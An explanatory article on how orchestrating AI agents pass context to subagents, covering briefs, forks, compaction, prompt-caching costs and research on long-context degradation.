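# Limits on sharing full context between an orchestrating AI agent and its subagents

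## What does a subagent see when an orchestrator gives it a task?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other AI agents, called subagents, and combines their results. In many coding assistants and research tools, one agent exchanges messages with the user while others search files, read web pages or write code. A subagent's work depends heavily on the text it starts with, which can include much or little of the orchestrator's context.

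A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. Each output depends on those weights and on the context, all the text available to the model at that moment. A fact about the current job can affect the output only if it is in one of the two. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Subagents* that the maximum is usually around 1,000,000 tokens, or some 750,000 words, and has grown little in two years.

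Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a harness, the software that sends the context to the model, runs whatever tool the model's output calls for (a web search, a file edit, a shell command), adds the result to the context and calls the model again until the job is done. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the user's messages, the model's outputs, and the tool calls and their results. The context is nearly the same as the transcript in a short job, but the two often differ in a long one because many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier transcript in the context with a summary to free room in the window.

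Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts and code that coordinates them. The contexts are deliberately separate, so a subagent can read thousands of lines of test output without any of it taking up room in the orchestrator's context window.

### One delegation, step by step

A handoff is any passing of work and information from one agent to another, in either direction. To hand a task to a subagent, the orchestrator's model makes a tool call containing a brief, the text that tells the subagent what to do. The harness opens a new context, adds the brief and some standing material, and starts a model on it. The subagent works through its own loop of tool calls. When it finishes, the harness copies its final message into the orchestrator's context and leaves the rest of the transcript in the subagent's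 context.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives token counts for each of these steps in a simulated session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. After the agent has fixed a login bug, the user asks it, in 40 tokens, to have a subagent research how the program handles session timeouts, and then to fix it. The conversation so far, including file contents, test results and edits, is about 11,900 tokens long. The subagent starts with a 120-token brief and about 3,700 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, reads 6,100 tokens of files, and returns a 420-token result. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and would differ for another task, but they show how short a brief can be in normal use, at about one token for every hundred in the conversation.

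Some research systems publish the exact form of the call. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe an orchestrator that never touches the environment itself and can only delegate or finish. Each delegation has four fields:

- `task_instruction`, a detailed and actionable instruction for the subagent;
- `context`, additional material that the orchestrator distils from earlier attempts;
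- `model`, the language model that will run the subagent;
- `tools`, the subset of tools the subagent may use.

The paper defines a subagent as a tuple Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*), for instruction, context, tools and model. The subagent conditions only on *I* and *C*. Only the instruction and model are required, so an orchestrator can make a valid call with no context. The subagent typically returns a short summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and error messages if the work failed.

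Claude Code has no separate context field. Anthropic tells developers that the brief is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, and that any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs should go directly into it. The harness adds other material by itself. According to Anthropic's list of what loads at startup, an ordinary subagent's first context contains:

- a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions for that type of subagent, with details such as the working directory;
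- the brief;
- the CLAUDE.md files, in which users keep lasting instructions and project conventions;
- a snapshot of the project's state in git, the version-control system;
- the full text of any skills (reusable instruction files) that the subagent's definition names;
- in some sessions, a list of the other named agents that are running.

A subagent usually starts without the conversation with the user, the files the orchestrator has read, the skills it has invoked or the notes it has kept from earlier sessions. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, also skip the CLAUDE.md files and the git snapshot, which keeps research fast and cheap. Unlike other subagents, a fork starts with a copy of the orchestrator's transcript.

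### What "complete context" could mean

People who say that a subagent should have the complete context may mean any of five things, and a system can supply one without the others.

Claude Code does not forward the user's exact words to a subagent by default, though they are the least context one could ask for. Even when a user names a particular subagent, the message goes to the orchestrator, which writes the brief. Willison, for example, sent Claude Code a screenshot of a page that compares versions of a text, and asked it to highlight the individual characters that had changed in a darker red or green. Claude Code's brief to its Explore subagent asked for the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styles behind the page, but did not mention darker colours or individual characters. The subagent therefore searched without knowing what change Willison wanted. The omission did no harm in this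 case, because the subagent only had to find code, and Willison reports that its answer gave the orchestrator everything it needed to start editing.

Ruan and colleagues take more care on this point. In two of their three test set-ups, the harness pastes the user's original question into every subagent's prompt, whatever the orchestrator writes. One of their published runs suggests why that is prudent. The question was how many figures in a museum's set of twelve zodiac animals have a hand visible. In its first brief the orchestrator added a gloss of its own, that animal paws and hooves should not count. By its seventh call it was treating that gloss as something the question specified. (The final answer, eleven, was still correct.)

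A larger demand is that the subagent receive the whole transcript. A user's wishes usually build up over several messages, through corrections, reactions to a first draft, and rejected approaches. Tool results also hold much of what the orchestrator has found out about the problem. After compaction, the stored transcript contains more than the orchestrator still has in context, so sharing everything that happened is different from sharing everything the orchestrator has.

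Reasoning is harder to pin down. In the AOrchestra format the orchestrator writes its reasoning in a field of its own, beside the parameters of the call, and the subagent does not receive it. In the seventh call of the museum run, that field quoted a description of the figures which said that every animal except the snake holds an object, and concluded that the answer was probably eleven. The subagent received the observations about the snake and the other figures, but neither the quotation nor the conclusion. Only in the ninth call did the orchestrator pass on eleven as a candidate answer to check. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes the same gap from the receiving end: a subagent that reviews finished code does not know which tradeoffs the main agent considered, which approaches it rejected or what it assumed. (The guide counts this as an advantage for reviewing.)

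Some of an orchestrator's processing never becomes text, because a model performs a great deal of computation between one token and the next. A subagent with the same weights will still repeat essentially the same computation if it reads the same tokens. However, it cannot exactly reconstruct written reasoning that the harness left out of its copy, and a subagent that runs on a different model will process even identical text differently.

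What a subagent can see also depends on whether it shares files and a software environment with the other agents. A Claude Code subagent normally starts in the same working directory as the orchestrator and can open the same files, so in principle it can recover a good deal of context by reading. But it has to find the right files and spend tokens on them, and it has little reason to look for a file that the brief doesn't mention. In other systems, agents don't share files. When Ruan and colleagues ran their system on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, each subagent worked in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computer's environment. Software that an earlier subagent had installed was gone, so the orchestrator had to list in the context field which steps the next one should repeat.

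The last candidate is what the other subagents are finding as they work. By default, Claude Code runs up to 20 subagents at a time in the background while the orchestrator and the user keep working. Anthropic's guide to using subagents says that they report to the main conversation and cannot talk to one another. The company's reference documentation describes a partial remedy, in which a subagent has a messaging tool and a list of named agents it can write to. But the list is a snapshot taken when the subagent starts, and it doesn't include the other agents' findings. Even a long brief can't include what other subagents discover after it is written.

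### Shared weights and separate contexts

The difference in context between an orchestrator and its subagents matters even when they are the same model. Willison describes a coding agent as dispatching "a fresh copy of itself", and a subagent that a user defines in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. The two instances share weights, and therefore whatever training put there, such as knowledge of programming languages and world history, a style of writing, and a tendency to follow instructions or to ask before deleting things. But a fresh copy lacks what a user said to the orchestrator this morning or what a search turned up five minutes ago, because those facts exist only in the orchestrator's context.

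Suppose a user mentions early in a session that nobody should touch the customer database before Friday. An orchestrator and a subagent running on the same model are about equally likely to follow that rule if it is in their context. But only the orchestrator's context includes the user's message, so the subagent can't take the rule into account unless the brief includes it.

Short briefs are workable because a subagent often has the same weights as the orchestrator. The orchestrator doesn't have to explain what a login page is, and a subagent with the same weights will probably read an ambiguous phrase much as the orchestrator would. But the weights aren't always the same. The AOrchestra format includes a choice of model in every call, partly to save money, and some Claude Code users send routine searches to a smaller model for the same reason.

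### The claim in its strongest form

There is a serious argument that a subagent can nonetheless know everything its orchestrator knows. An orchestrator's next output depends on its weights and its context, apart from some randomness in how the harness picks each token. Many instances can use the same weights at once, and computers can copy the context's tokens without error. If a harness starts a second instance with the same weights and context, the two are identical at the moment of copying, so the second can't be less well informed. A human manager has to compress years of memory into a conversation to brief a colleague, but on this view an AI orchestrator compresses only to save resources or out of habit.

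Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would set product strategy, review code and answer customers, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision" and no gap between the firm's goals and those its employees pursue. In a passage from the essay's opening, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel bases this on the fact that AIs are digital, so people can copy and merge them. He is writing about future firms, not the subagents of present coding tools, but his scenario also assumes that a copy has the original's knowledge. Forks already make this partly true, since a fork in Claude Code has the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent.

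Stated this way, the claim covers the transcript, including the user's exact words if the transcript still holds them, and written reasoning if the harness keeps it in the text it copies. It does not cover files in a container that no longer exists, or anything the orchestrator or a sibling subagent learns after the copy. The strongest version of the claim is therefore that any context lost when a subagent starts is lost by choice.

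What a subagent sees matters because the user usually talks to one agent while another does the work. Claude Code does not give ordinary subagents the tool for asking the user questions, so a subagent that is unsure what the user meant must rely on its brief, its standing instructions and what it can find. Users can open a running subagent's transcript and type into it, but they first have to know that something is wrong. Subagents can also start other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A preference the user mentioned in passing may then have to be passed on through three briefs before it reaches the agent that edits the file, and only the first brief is written by an agent that had the user's words in its context.

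## Can the orchestrator's whole conversation be copied into every subagent?

Copying the whole transcript into each subagent would spare the orchestrator from choosing what to put in a brief, and most transcripts would fit. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens for its four current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 of them for input. The independent site AI Toolbox reports 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Google Cloud's *Long context* now recommends starting with everything in the window, whereas developers used to filter text out of their prompts to save tokens.

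Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation at 25,000 and a research paper PDF at 125,000. An agent that has read a few documentation pages, a couple of dozen source files and the output of several test runs might have a transcript of 150,000 tokens, more than twelve times as long as the login-bug session in Anthropic's illustration. A copy would take up 15% of a million-token window and leave the subagent 850,000 tokens for its own work.

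A large codebase is much bigger than that. *Gemini 3 Pro 1 Million Token Context Window Explained*, a post by the software vendor SentiSight.ai, equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of code, or 20 tokens a line. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, which makes each line 80 characters long. Many real lines are half that length, so a million tokens might hold closer to 100,000 lines. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, mentions two programs that large groups of agents wrote as demonstrations, a C compiler of 100,000 lines and a web browser of 200,000. Even at 100,000 lines per window, the compiler would fill one window and the browser would need two. An orchestrator on a project of that size has read only part of the code, so a copy of its transcript contains only that part.

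The subagent's model can also limit how much room is left after copying. In Claude Code, each subagent has the context window of its own model, and some older models that Anthropic still lists, such as Claude Opus 4.1, hold 200,000 tokens. Copying a 150,000-token conversation into a subagent on that model would leave it 50,000 tokens.

### When the orchestrator no longer has the full record

A harness can only copy the orchestrator's context as it stands when it makes the copy. Suppose the user's warning about the customer database came in the third message, and compaction has since replaced that message with a summary that omits the warning. Any subagent that later receives a copy, even an exact one, will also lack the warning.

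After a harness compacts the orchestrator's conversation, the original messages may still exist on disk. The harness could in principle load them into a subagent, which would then have more context than the orchestrator. But if the harness compacted the conversation because the window was full, the original messages plus those added since won't fit into another window of the same size.

Some harnesses summarize a conversation long before it fills the context window. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic extended a Claude Code feature called idle compaction to the desktop app and the VS Code editor. When a user leaves a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens idle, Claude Code prepares a summary, which it uses for the next message if the stored computation for the conversation has expired. A conversation of that length can fill as little as a fifth of a million-token window, so the benefit of summarizing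 it is lower cost. Cost also decides whether it is sensible to copy a transcript into eight subagents.

### What it costs to read the copy

A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole context again every time. An agent that makes 20 model calls reads its starting text 20 times. If each of *S* subagents starts with *T* copied tokens and makes *C* model calls, together they read *T* × *S* × *C* tokens of copied text.

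If 8 subagents make 20 calls each, including a 150,000-token transcript in every call adds 24 million input tokens. Replacing the transcript with a 5,000-token brief, which is long compared with the 120-token brief in Anthropic's illustration, reduces that to 0.8 million. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, so the transcript copies would cost $96 and the briefs $3.20. Both figures exclude whatever the subagents read and write for themselves.

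Prompt caching reduces both sums. For each token, a model computes intermediate results that depend on that token and every token before it. The provider can store those results for the start of a request. If a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider loads the stored results and computes only what follows. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes this as resuming from a prefix of the prompt. The results also depend on the model's weights, so a different model can't use them even when the text is identical.

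If a request changes near the beginning, the provider can't reuse the cache for anything after the change. According to Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an early version of the company's documentation, a request begins with the tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. If a harness removes one tool from a subagent's list, the provider has to reprocess everything from that point on, including 150,000 tokens of unchanged conversation.

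On Opus 5.5, writing to the cache costs $5 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.20. If the orchestrator's conversation is still cached when the subagents start, all 160 calls pay the lower rate, and the $96 cost falls to $4.80. The cost varies considerably between models. OpenAI charges $1 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports a price of $0.40 for its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows that the company's top model of June 2026 also cost $1 per million, five times the price of its November successor, Fable 5.2.

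| Model | Ordinary input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | 24 million tokens, uncached | 24 million tokens, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $96 | $4.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $192 | $4.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1 | $240 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $240 | $24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $192 | $9.60 |

The last column is a best case. If the orchestrator's conversation has dropped out of the cache, one request has to store it again, and the Opus total rises to $5.52. If each of the eight subagents has its own system prompt or list of tools, each has to store its own copy of the conversation, and the total is $10.56. Caching also lowers the total for the short briefs, to about $0.35. In the best case, a full copy on Opus 5.5 still costs about fourteen times as much as a brief, compared with thirty times without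 caching, but the difference is less than $5 for the whole job.

Cached text also expires. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes, so if a subagent spends six minutes waiting for a test suite, its next call costs 75 cents for the same 150,000 tokens that would have cost 3 cents from the cache. The harness can instead store them for an hour for $1.20. To keep the cache from expiring, Anthropic changed Claude Code on 4 November 2026 so that, on every provider, a background subagent stops waiting for a shell command after three minutes and leaves it running in the background.

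A short brief can end up costing more than a full copy, because a subagent that lacks the orchestrator's context often has to read the same files again. Those files are billed at the full rate when they are stored and at the cached rate on every later call. At the Opus prices above, a full copy costs about 56 cents more per subagent than a 5,000-token brief. The brief's saving is gone if the subagent has to read about 65,000 tokens, or some 26 average web pages, that were already in the orchestrator's transcript. A subagent with only a brief also takes longer to get started. Anthropic says that a fork costs less than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context. These figures support that for tasks that need a large share of the context, but the brief is cheaper for a task that needs two files out of fifty.

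Long transcripts also raise the price per token on some models. When a request to GPT-6 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices for the whole request. Copying a 300,000-token transcript into the same eight subagents would cost $96 even with every token cached, four times the cost of copying a transcript half as long. Anthropic adds no such surcharge on most of its current models, even for a million-token request.

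The exception is Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, whose prices rise fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, cached tokens included. Haiku subagents also couldn't use an Opus orchestrator's cache. Even so, the 150,000-token transcript would cost about $1.29 for eight Haiku subagents sharing one newly stored copy, which is less than eight copies on Opus. Sharing the orchestrator's cache is therefore not always the cheapest way to share a transcript, though the cheaper option here means running the subagents on a weaker model.

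### How a fork works

Several harnesses now make such copies themselves, in the form of forks. The name comes from the Unix operation that duplicates a running program.

Claude Code's outside users first got forks in April 2026, as an opt-in feature, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. Anthropic (2026) announced in its digest for 10–14 August that fork mode had become the default in interactive sessions, and from version 2.1.302 it is on by default everywhere. With fork mode on, the orchestrator's model can start a fork by requesting that type of subagent, but other types still begin with a fresh context.

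Users can start a fork themselves by typing `/subtask` and a task. The command was `/fork` until July, when, as Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates*, explains, that name passed to a command that copies the conversation into an independent background session. (Confusingly, a skill with the setting `context: fork` runs in a subagent that does not get the conversation.)

Anthropic recommends forks for tasks that are hard to explain well enough in a brief, and for trying several approaches side by side from the same starting point. A fork keeps the tools that Claude Code withholds from other subagents. For example, an ordinary subagent at the deepest permitted layer loses the delegation tool, but the tool stays in a fork's list, even though calling it only returns an error. It probably stays there because removing it would change the start of the request and invalidate the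 cache.

*Multi-Agent Orchestration*, an outside analysis of Claude Code's source code, describes how the harness builds the copy. It leaves the orchestrator's system prompt, tools and conversation identical to the last byte and adds two messages at the end:

1. a copy of the orchestrator's latest output, including its written reasoning and its tool calls;
2. a message with placeholder results for those tool calls, worded identically in every fork, followed by the task for this particular fork.

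If the orchestrator starts eight forks at once, their contexts differ only in the task at the end, so all eight can use the same stored computation for everything before it.

The closing message also contains ten fixed rules. A fork must not delegate its work again, start a conversation or stray from its task, and it must report facts in under 500 words. The harness needs such rules because the rest of the context comes from the orchestrator, whose job is to talk to the user and delegate work, and without them the model would probably keep doing that job. A useful fork's context therefore has to differ from the orchestrator's at least by including rules like these.

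The fork then works in the background. It can share the orchestrator's files, or the harness can give it a separate working copy of the project so that its edits don't conflict with others. If the fork starts with 150,000 tokens of context and sends back a 500-word report, the report is only about 670 tokens.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, added forks to its open-source Deep Agents framework in September 2026. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) explains that subagents with a fresh context were rereading files that the supervisor (its term for the orchestrator) had already read. Developers can now set each subagent to `isolated`, which remains the default, or `fork`. In fork mode, the harness copies the supervisor's entire state, including the conversation. It removes the tool call that started the subagent from the copy and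 puts the task description from that call into a user message, with a fixed preamble that explains the subagent's role. When the subagent finishes, its last message becomes the result of the original tool call.

One of their examples shows how much a fork can shorten a brief. The supervisor has traced an error to its source and tells a "fixer" subagent to update the retry logic "based on the timeout issue we identified" and add a regression test. A subagent without the conversation couldn't tell which issue that was. In another example, a subagent saves the user's lasting preferences and decisions to a file. It needs the full conversation because it has to search it for them, and a supervisor that could list everything worth saving would already have done the subagent's job.

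Bengre and Curme advise against using forks for reviewers, because the supervisor's conclusions might sway them. They also advise against forks for several researchers working in parallel on self-contained questions, because each copy would add tokens the researcher doesn't need. They say forking can be faster and cheaper but publish no measurements.

Unlike either of those systems, CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent, makes a fork by default, so a subagent gets the full conversation whenever the orchestrator's call doesn't name a subagent type. In Claude Code, a call without a type goes to a general-purpose subagent, which starts without the orchestrator's conversation.

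### Cognition's "smart friend"

A fork in Claude Code runs on the same model as its parent. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried copying the context into a different, more capable model. In October 2025 it released SWE-1.5, its own fast model, which was somewhat less capable than the best available, and gave the model a tool for consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-1.5, the cheaper of the two, did the work and decided when a problem was hard enough to need advice. Yan calls the adviser a "smart friend".

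Cognition had to decide what the adviser should see. If SWE-1.5 selected an extract, it might leave out a fact that the more capable model would have recognised as important. Yan reports that sharing a fork of the full context was "a reasonable 80/20 solution", meaning it brought most of the benefit for a small part of the effort. Broad questions, such as what to do next, also worked better than narrow ones. Both choices let the stronger model decide what is relevant.

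Missing context still hurt quality. In Yan's example, the working model asks a question that depends on the contents of `important_file.py`, which it has never opened. Sharing the full transcript doesn't help, because the file isn't in it. By default, the adviser tended to make up theories about the file. Cognition instead had the adviser tell the working model to read the file and ask again. Cognition also encouraged the adviser to comment on anything important in the transcript, not just the question, which Yan says generally led to more interesting exchanges.

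The pairing with SWE-1.5 still fell short because the model was too weak at recognising when to ask for help and what to ask. Copying the full conversation does not help if the model never makes the call. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but was still not good enough. The arrangement worked well when both models were among the strongest available. Cognition ran Claude and GPT models together in production, and Yan reports real gains in the trickiest cases. He gives no figures and does not compare a full copy with a partial one, so "80/20" is an experienced builder's judgement of his own product.

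A different model also can't use the orchestrator's cache, but the full copy is still affordable for a short consultation on a hard problem. An adviser typically answers in one call, whereas a working subagent might make twenty, and reading 150,000 tokens once costs 60 cents at the ordinary Opus 5.5 rate.

### What a fork still lacks

The strongest version of the claim was that any context lost when a subagent starts is lost by choice. Forks support this for the text in the orchestrator's context at that moment. A harness can copy all of it, the copy usually fits, and at late-2026 prices it can cost less than a dollar per subagent. The claim is much weaker for the context a subagent has later, when it makes decisions partway through the work.

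A fork in Claude Code receives the orchestrator's context, but that doesn't include the contents of a file nobody opened. The fork has tools and can open the file, but it needs a reason to look. If the orchestrator wrongly concluded early on that a directory was irrelevant, every fork starts with that conclusion in its context. A subagent given only a brief might search the directory because it hasn't been told the directory is irrelevant.

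A fork can also inherit gaps from its immediate parent, which in a nested system may itself be a subagent that started from a brief. If that brief left out the user's remark about Friday, the fork will lack it too. Only a fork of the main conversation is sure to start with everything the user's own agent still has in its context.

A copy also misses anything added to the orchestrator's conversation after the copy is made. Anthropic gives the example of a fork that drafts test cases while the user continues the implementation in the main session. Suppose the user later decides that a function should return an empty list instead of raising an error. The orchestrator's context now includes the decision, but the fork goes on writing tests for the old behaviour. If the two share a working directory, the fork may come across the changed code, but not the reason for the change. If the fork has a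 separate working copy of the project, it won't see the changed code either.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator can message a subagent that is already running. Since 3 November 2026, these messages have arrived sooner because the harness moves the subagent's current command to the background. But the orchestrator's model must first recognise that a new decision affects the fork, and then describe it. Copying the full conversation was meant to remove this need to select what to share, but the need returns every time something changes.

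The forks also diverge from one another. Yan argues that every edit involves implicit decisions about style, coding patterns and unusual cases, and that agents editing in parallel make conflicting decisions. A shared transcript prevents conflicts over anything the conversation has already settled, but not over questions that first come up during the work. One fork may decide that a missing customer record should produce an error, while another writes code that expects an empty record, and both choices may be consistent with the 150,000 tokens they share. The forks can choose differently because their tasks differ and because harnesses usually leave some randomness in how the model picks each token.

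When Cognition had one Devin manage others, agents wrongly assumed that they shared state with their subagents, and subagents didn't by default tell the manager about discoveries that the rest of the team could use. Yan attributes the second problem to training, since the models had never worked in environments that called for such messages. One open problem he lists is how a subagent should report a discovery that ought to change what its siblings are doing. Copying the orchestrator's context at the start can't solve this, because the discovery hasn't been made yet.

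Whether a subagent also gets the orchestrator's written reasoning depends on the harness. In the version of Claude Code that *Multi-Agent Orchestration* describes, a fork receives the reasoning in the orchestrator's latest output. Older reasoning may be missing from the orchestrator's own context. Since 4 November 2026, for example, Claude Code can drop the model's earlier reasoning when a user resumes a conversation that began on an older version. After that, both the orchestrator and any new fork have the decisions without the reasons for them. The claim that the whole conversation can be copied is still literally true, because the subagent has everything the orchestrator still has. It would be false in a harness that kept the reasoning for the orchestrator and removed it only from the copy.

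Copying could continue after the subagents start, so that every agent receives every other agent's new messages as they appear. If eight subagents each add 50,000 tokens to a shared 150,000, every context grows to at least 550,000 tokens. That fits in the context window, leaving aside how accurately a model works with that much input. With 20 subagents, the most that Claude Code runs at once by default, the total is at least 1.15 million tokens, which exceeds the window. All the agents would also have to receive the messages in the same order to keep sharing one cache. Two agents could still make conflicting choices before either received the other's message.

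## Do models use everything in a long context?

Text that fits in a model's context window doesn't always affect the output. In the earlier example, a user warns that nobody should touch the customer database before Friday. If the transcript has since grown to 150,000 tokens, a fork's context still includes the warning, but to obey it forty steps later, the fork's model must connect one sentence near the start of its input with the command it is about to run. Models can fail to make this connection. Their accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, even when everything fits, an effect researchers call long-context degradation or context rot.

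How much the problem matters depends on the task. Finding one fact in a long text is easier than combining several, and following an instruction given much earlier is a separate skill. By late 2026, the best published scores for finding facts were close to perfect, but there is less evidence on the other two tasks, and it is less encouraging.

### Why text in the context may not affect the output

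Language models connect one part of a text with another through a mechanism called attention. Before producing a token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the weight of token *i* is

e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

Because the total attention weight is fixed, every extra token takes some of it from the relevant ones. If one relevant token scores 10 and all the others score 0, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 13% among 150,000 and about 2% among a million. It is a conjecture that this dilution causes the failures researchers observe, because a model can learn to give relevant tokens higher scores. The relevant token needs a score of 6.9 to get half the weight among 1,000 other tokens, and only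 11.9 among 150,000. Models also run many attention calculations in parallel in each of many layers, and one of them may still pick out the right token.

Models may also have had little training on long inputs. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length, so developers often trained early models on sequences of only 512 to 2,048 tokens, as Liu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). One model they tested, MPT-30B-Instruct, trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192, its full context window.

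*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) hypothesizes that such training lacks examples in which the important fact could be anywhere. The team retrained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens inside contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They report that the new model lost much less information from the middle of its input. This result supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra training might also correct a weakness that had another cause.

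Two further effects are better established, because researchers can produce them on demand. Passages that resemble the right one lead models to wrong answers. Accuracy can also depend on where in the input a fact appears, though this effect varies a good deal between models and tasks.

### From finding one sentence to combining several

The simplest test of how well a model uses a long context is the needle-in-a-haystack search. A tester hides a sentence (the needle) in a long document about other subjects (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can pass by matching words.

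*Lost in the Middle* tested how a model's accuracy depends on where the answer appears in its input. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had put to Google and paired each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when the right passage came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it had only the right passage, and 56.1% when it had no passages. With the right passage in the middle of 20 or 30, its accuracy could be lower than with no passages. Even the inputs with 30 passages were only about 6,000 tokens long, which is short by current standards.

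This U-shaped curve has not held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally recalled facts best near the end. In long inputs, they often recalled a fact in the middle better than one at the start. This is worse for a fork than a U-shaped curve would be, because the user's original request is usually near the start of the transcript.

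*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added tasks with several needles, and tasks in which the model has to combine what it finds. In one, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. In another, it has to name the most frequent words in the whole input. All 17 models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all were close to perfect at finding a single needle. On the full set of tasks, only about half stayed above the pass mark at 32,000 tokens, even though that mark was only the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

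In 2025 the NoLiMa benchmark removed the words shared by the question and the needle. *Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, quotes an example in which the question asks which character has been to Helsinki and the needle mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts* reports that 10 of the 12 models tested fell to half their short-text performance or less at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7%. *Context Rot* points out that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so NoLiMa tests knowledge as well as search. But each model has the same knowledge at every length, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the decline.

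NoLiMa resembles a subagent's task more closely than the plain needle test does. The user's warning might refer to "the customer database", while the command the subagent is about to run names a server and a table called `accounts_v2` and shares no words with the warning.

### Length, distraction and distance

Hong and colleagues work at Chroma, which sells retrieval tools that select relevant text so that a model can read less. Their July 2025 results suit that business, but they also released their code. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping the question and needle fixed while adding irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the question and needle were less similar in meaning. They also tested 11 needle positions and found no notable difference.

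They also wrote distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a college professor's advice and another gave advice the speaker no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. An agent's transcript contains a lot of similar text, such as first drafts, rejected approaches and file contents from before the latest edit, all on the same subject as the current version.

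In their most realistic test, models answered 306 questions about long chat histories, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering improved results with both versions, but models still did better with the short one. In some of the errors, the model declined to answer. For example, when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history didn't give the dates, although it did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the full histories also contain distractors and require the model to search for the relevant parts.

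Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems, then checked whether the model could still recite each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. In one example, the filler was 25,000 spaces. The model restated that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, worked out that x2 is 100, and then concluded that it couldn't solve the problem because it didn't have the value of x2.

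In a further experiment, they masked the filler so that the model gave it no attention. This ruled out dilution and left the distance between the facts and the question as the only difference from the short problem. Llama still lost 50 points on adding up variables, from a baseline of 97%, and 19.6 points on school mathematics, from 86.1%. But distance can't explain everything either. When the team put the spaces before the facts, so that the facts were right next to the question, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Each experiment removed one suspected cause and left the other, so the simplest reading is that both contribute.

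Du and colleagues checked exact recitation only on two small open models, and the larger closed models they tested generally lost less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics with 30,000 spaces in the prompt and nothing on adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. The evidence therefore supports *Despite Perfect Retrieval* well for small models of that period but only partly for the best ones. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues the opposite. It requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers, in texts of up to a million characters, which helps separate a failure to find a fact from a failure to use it.

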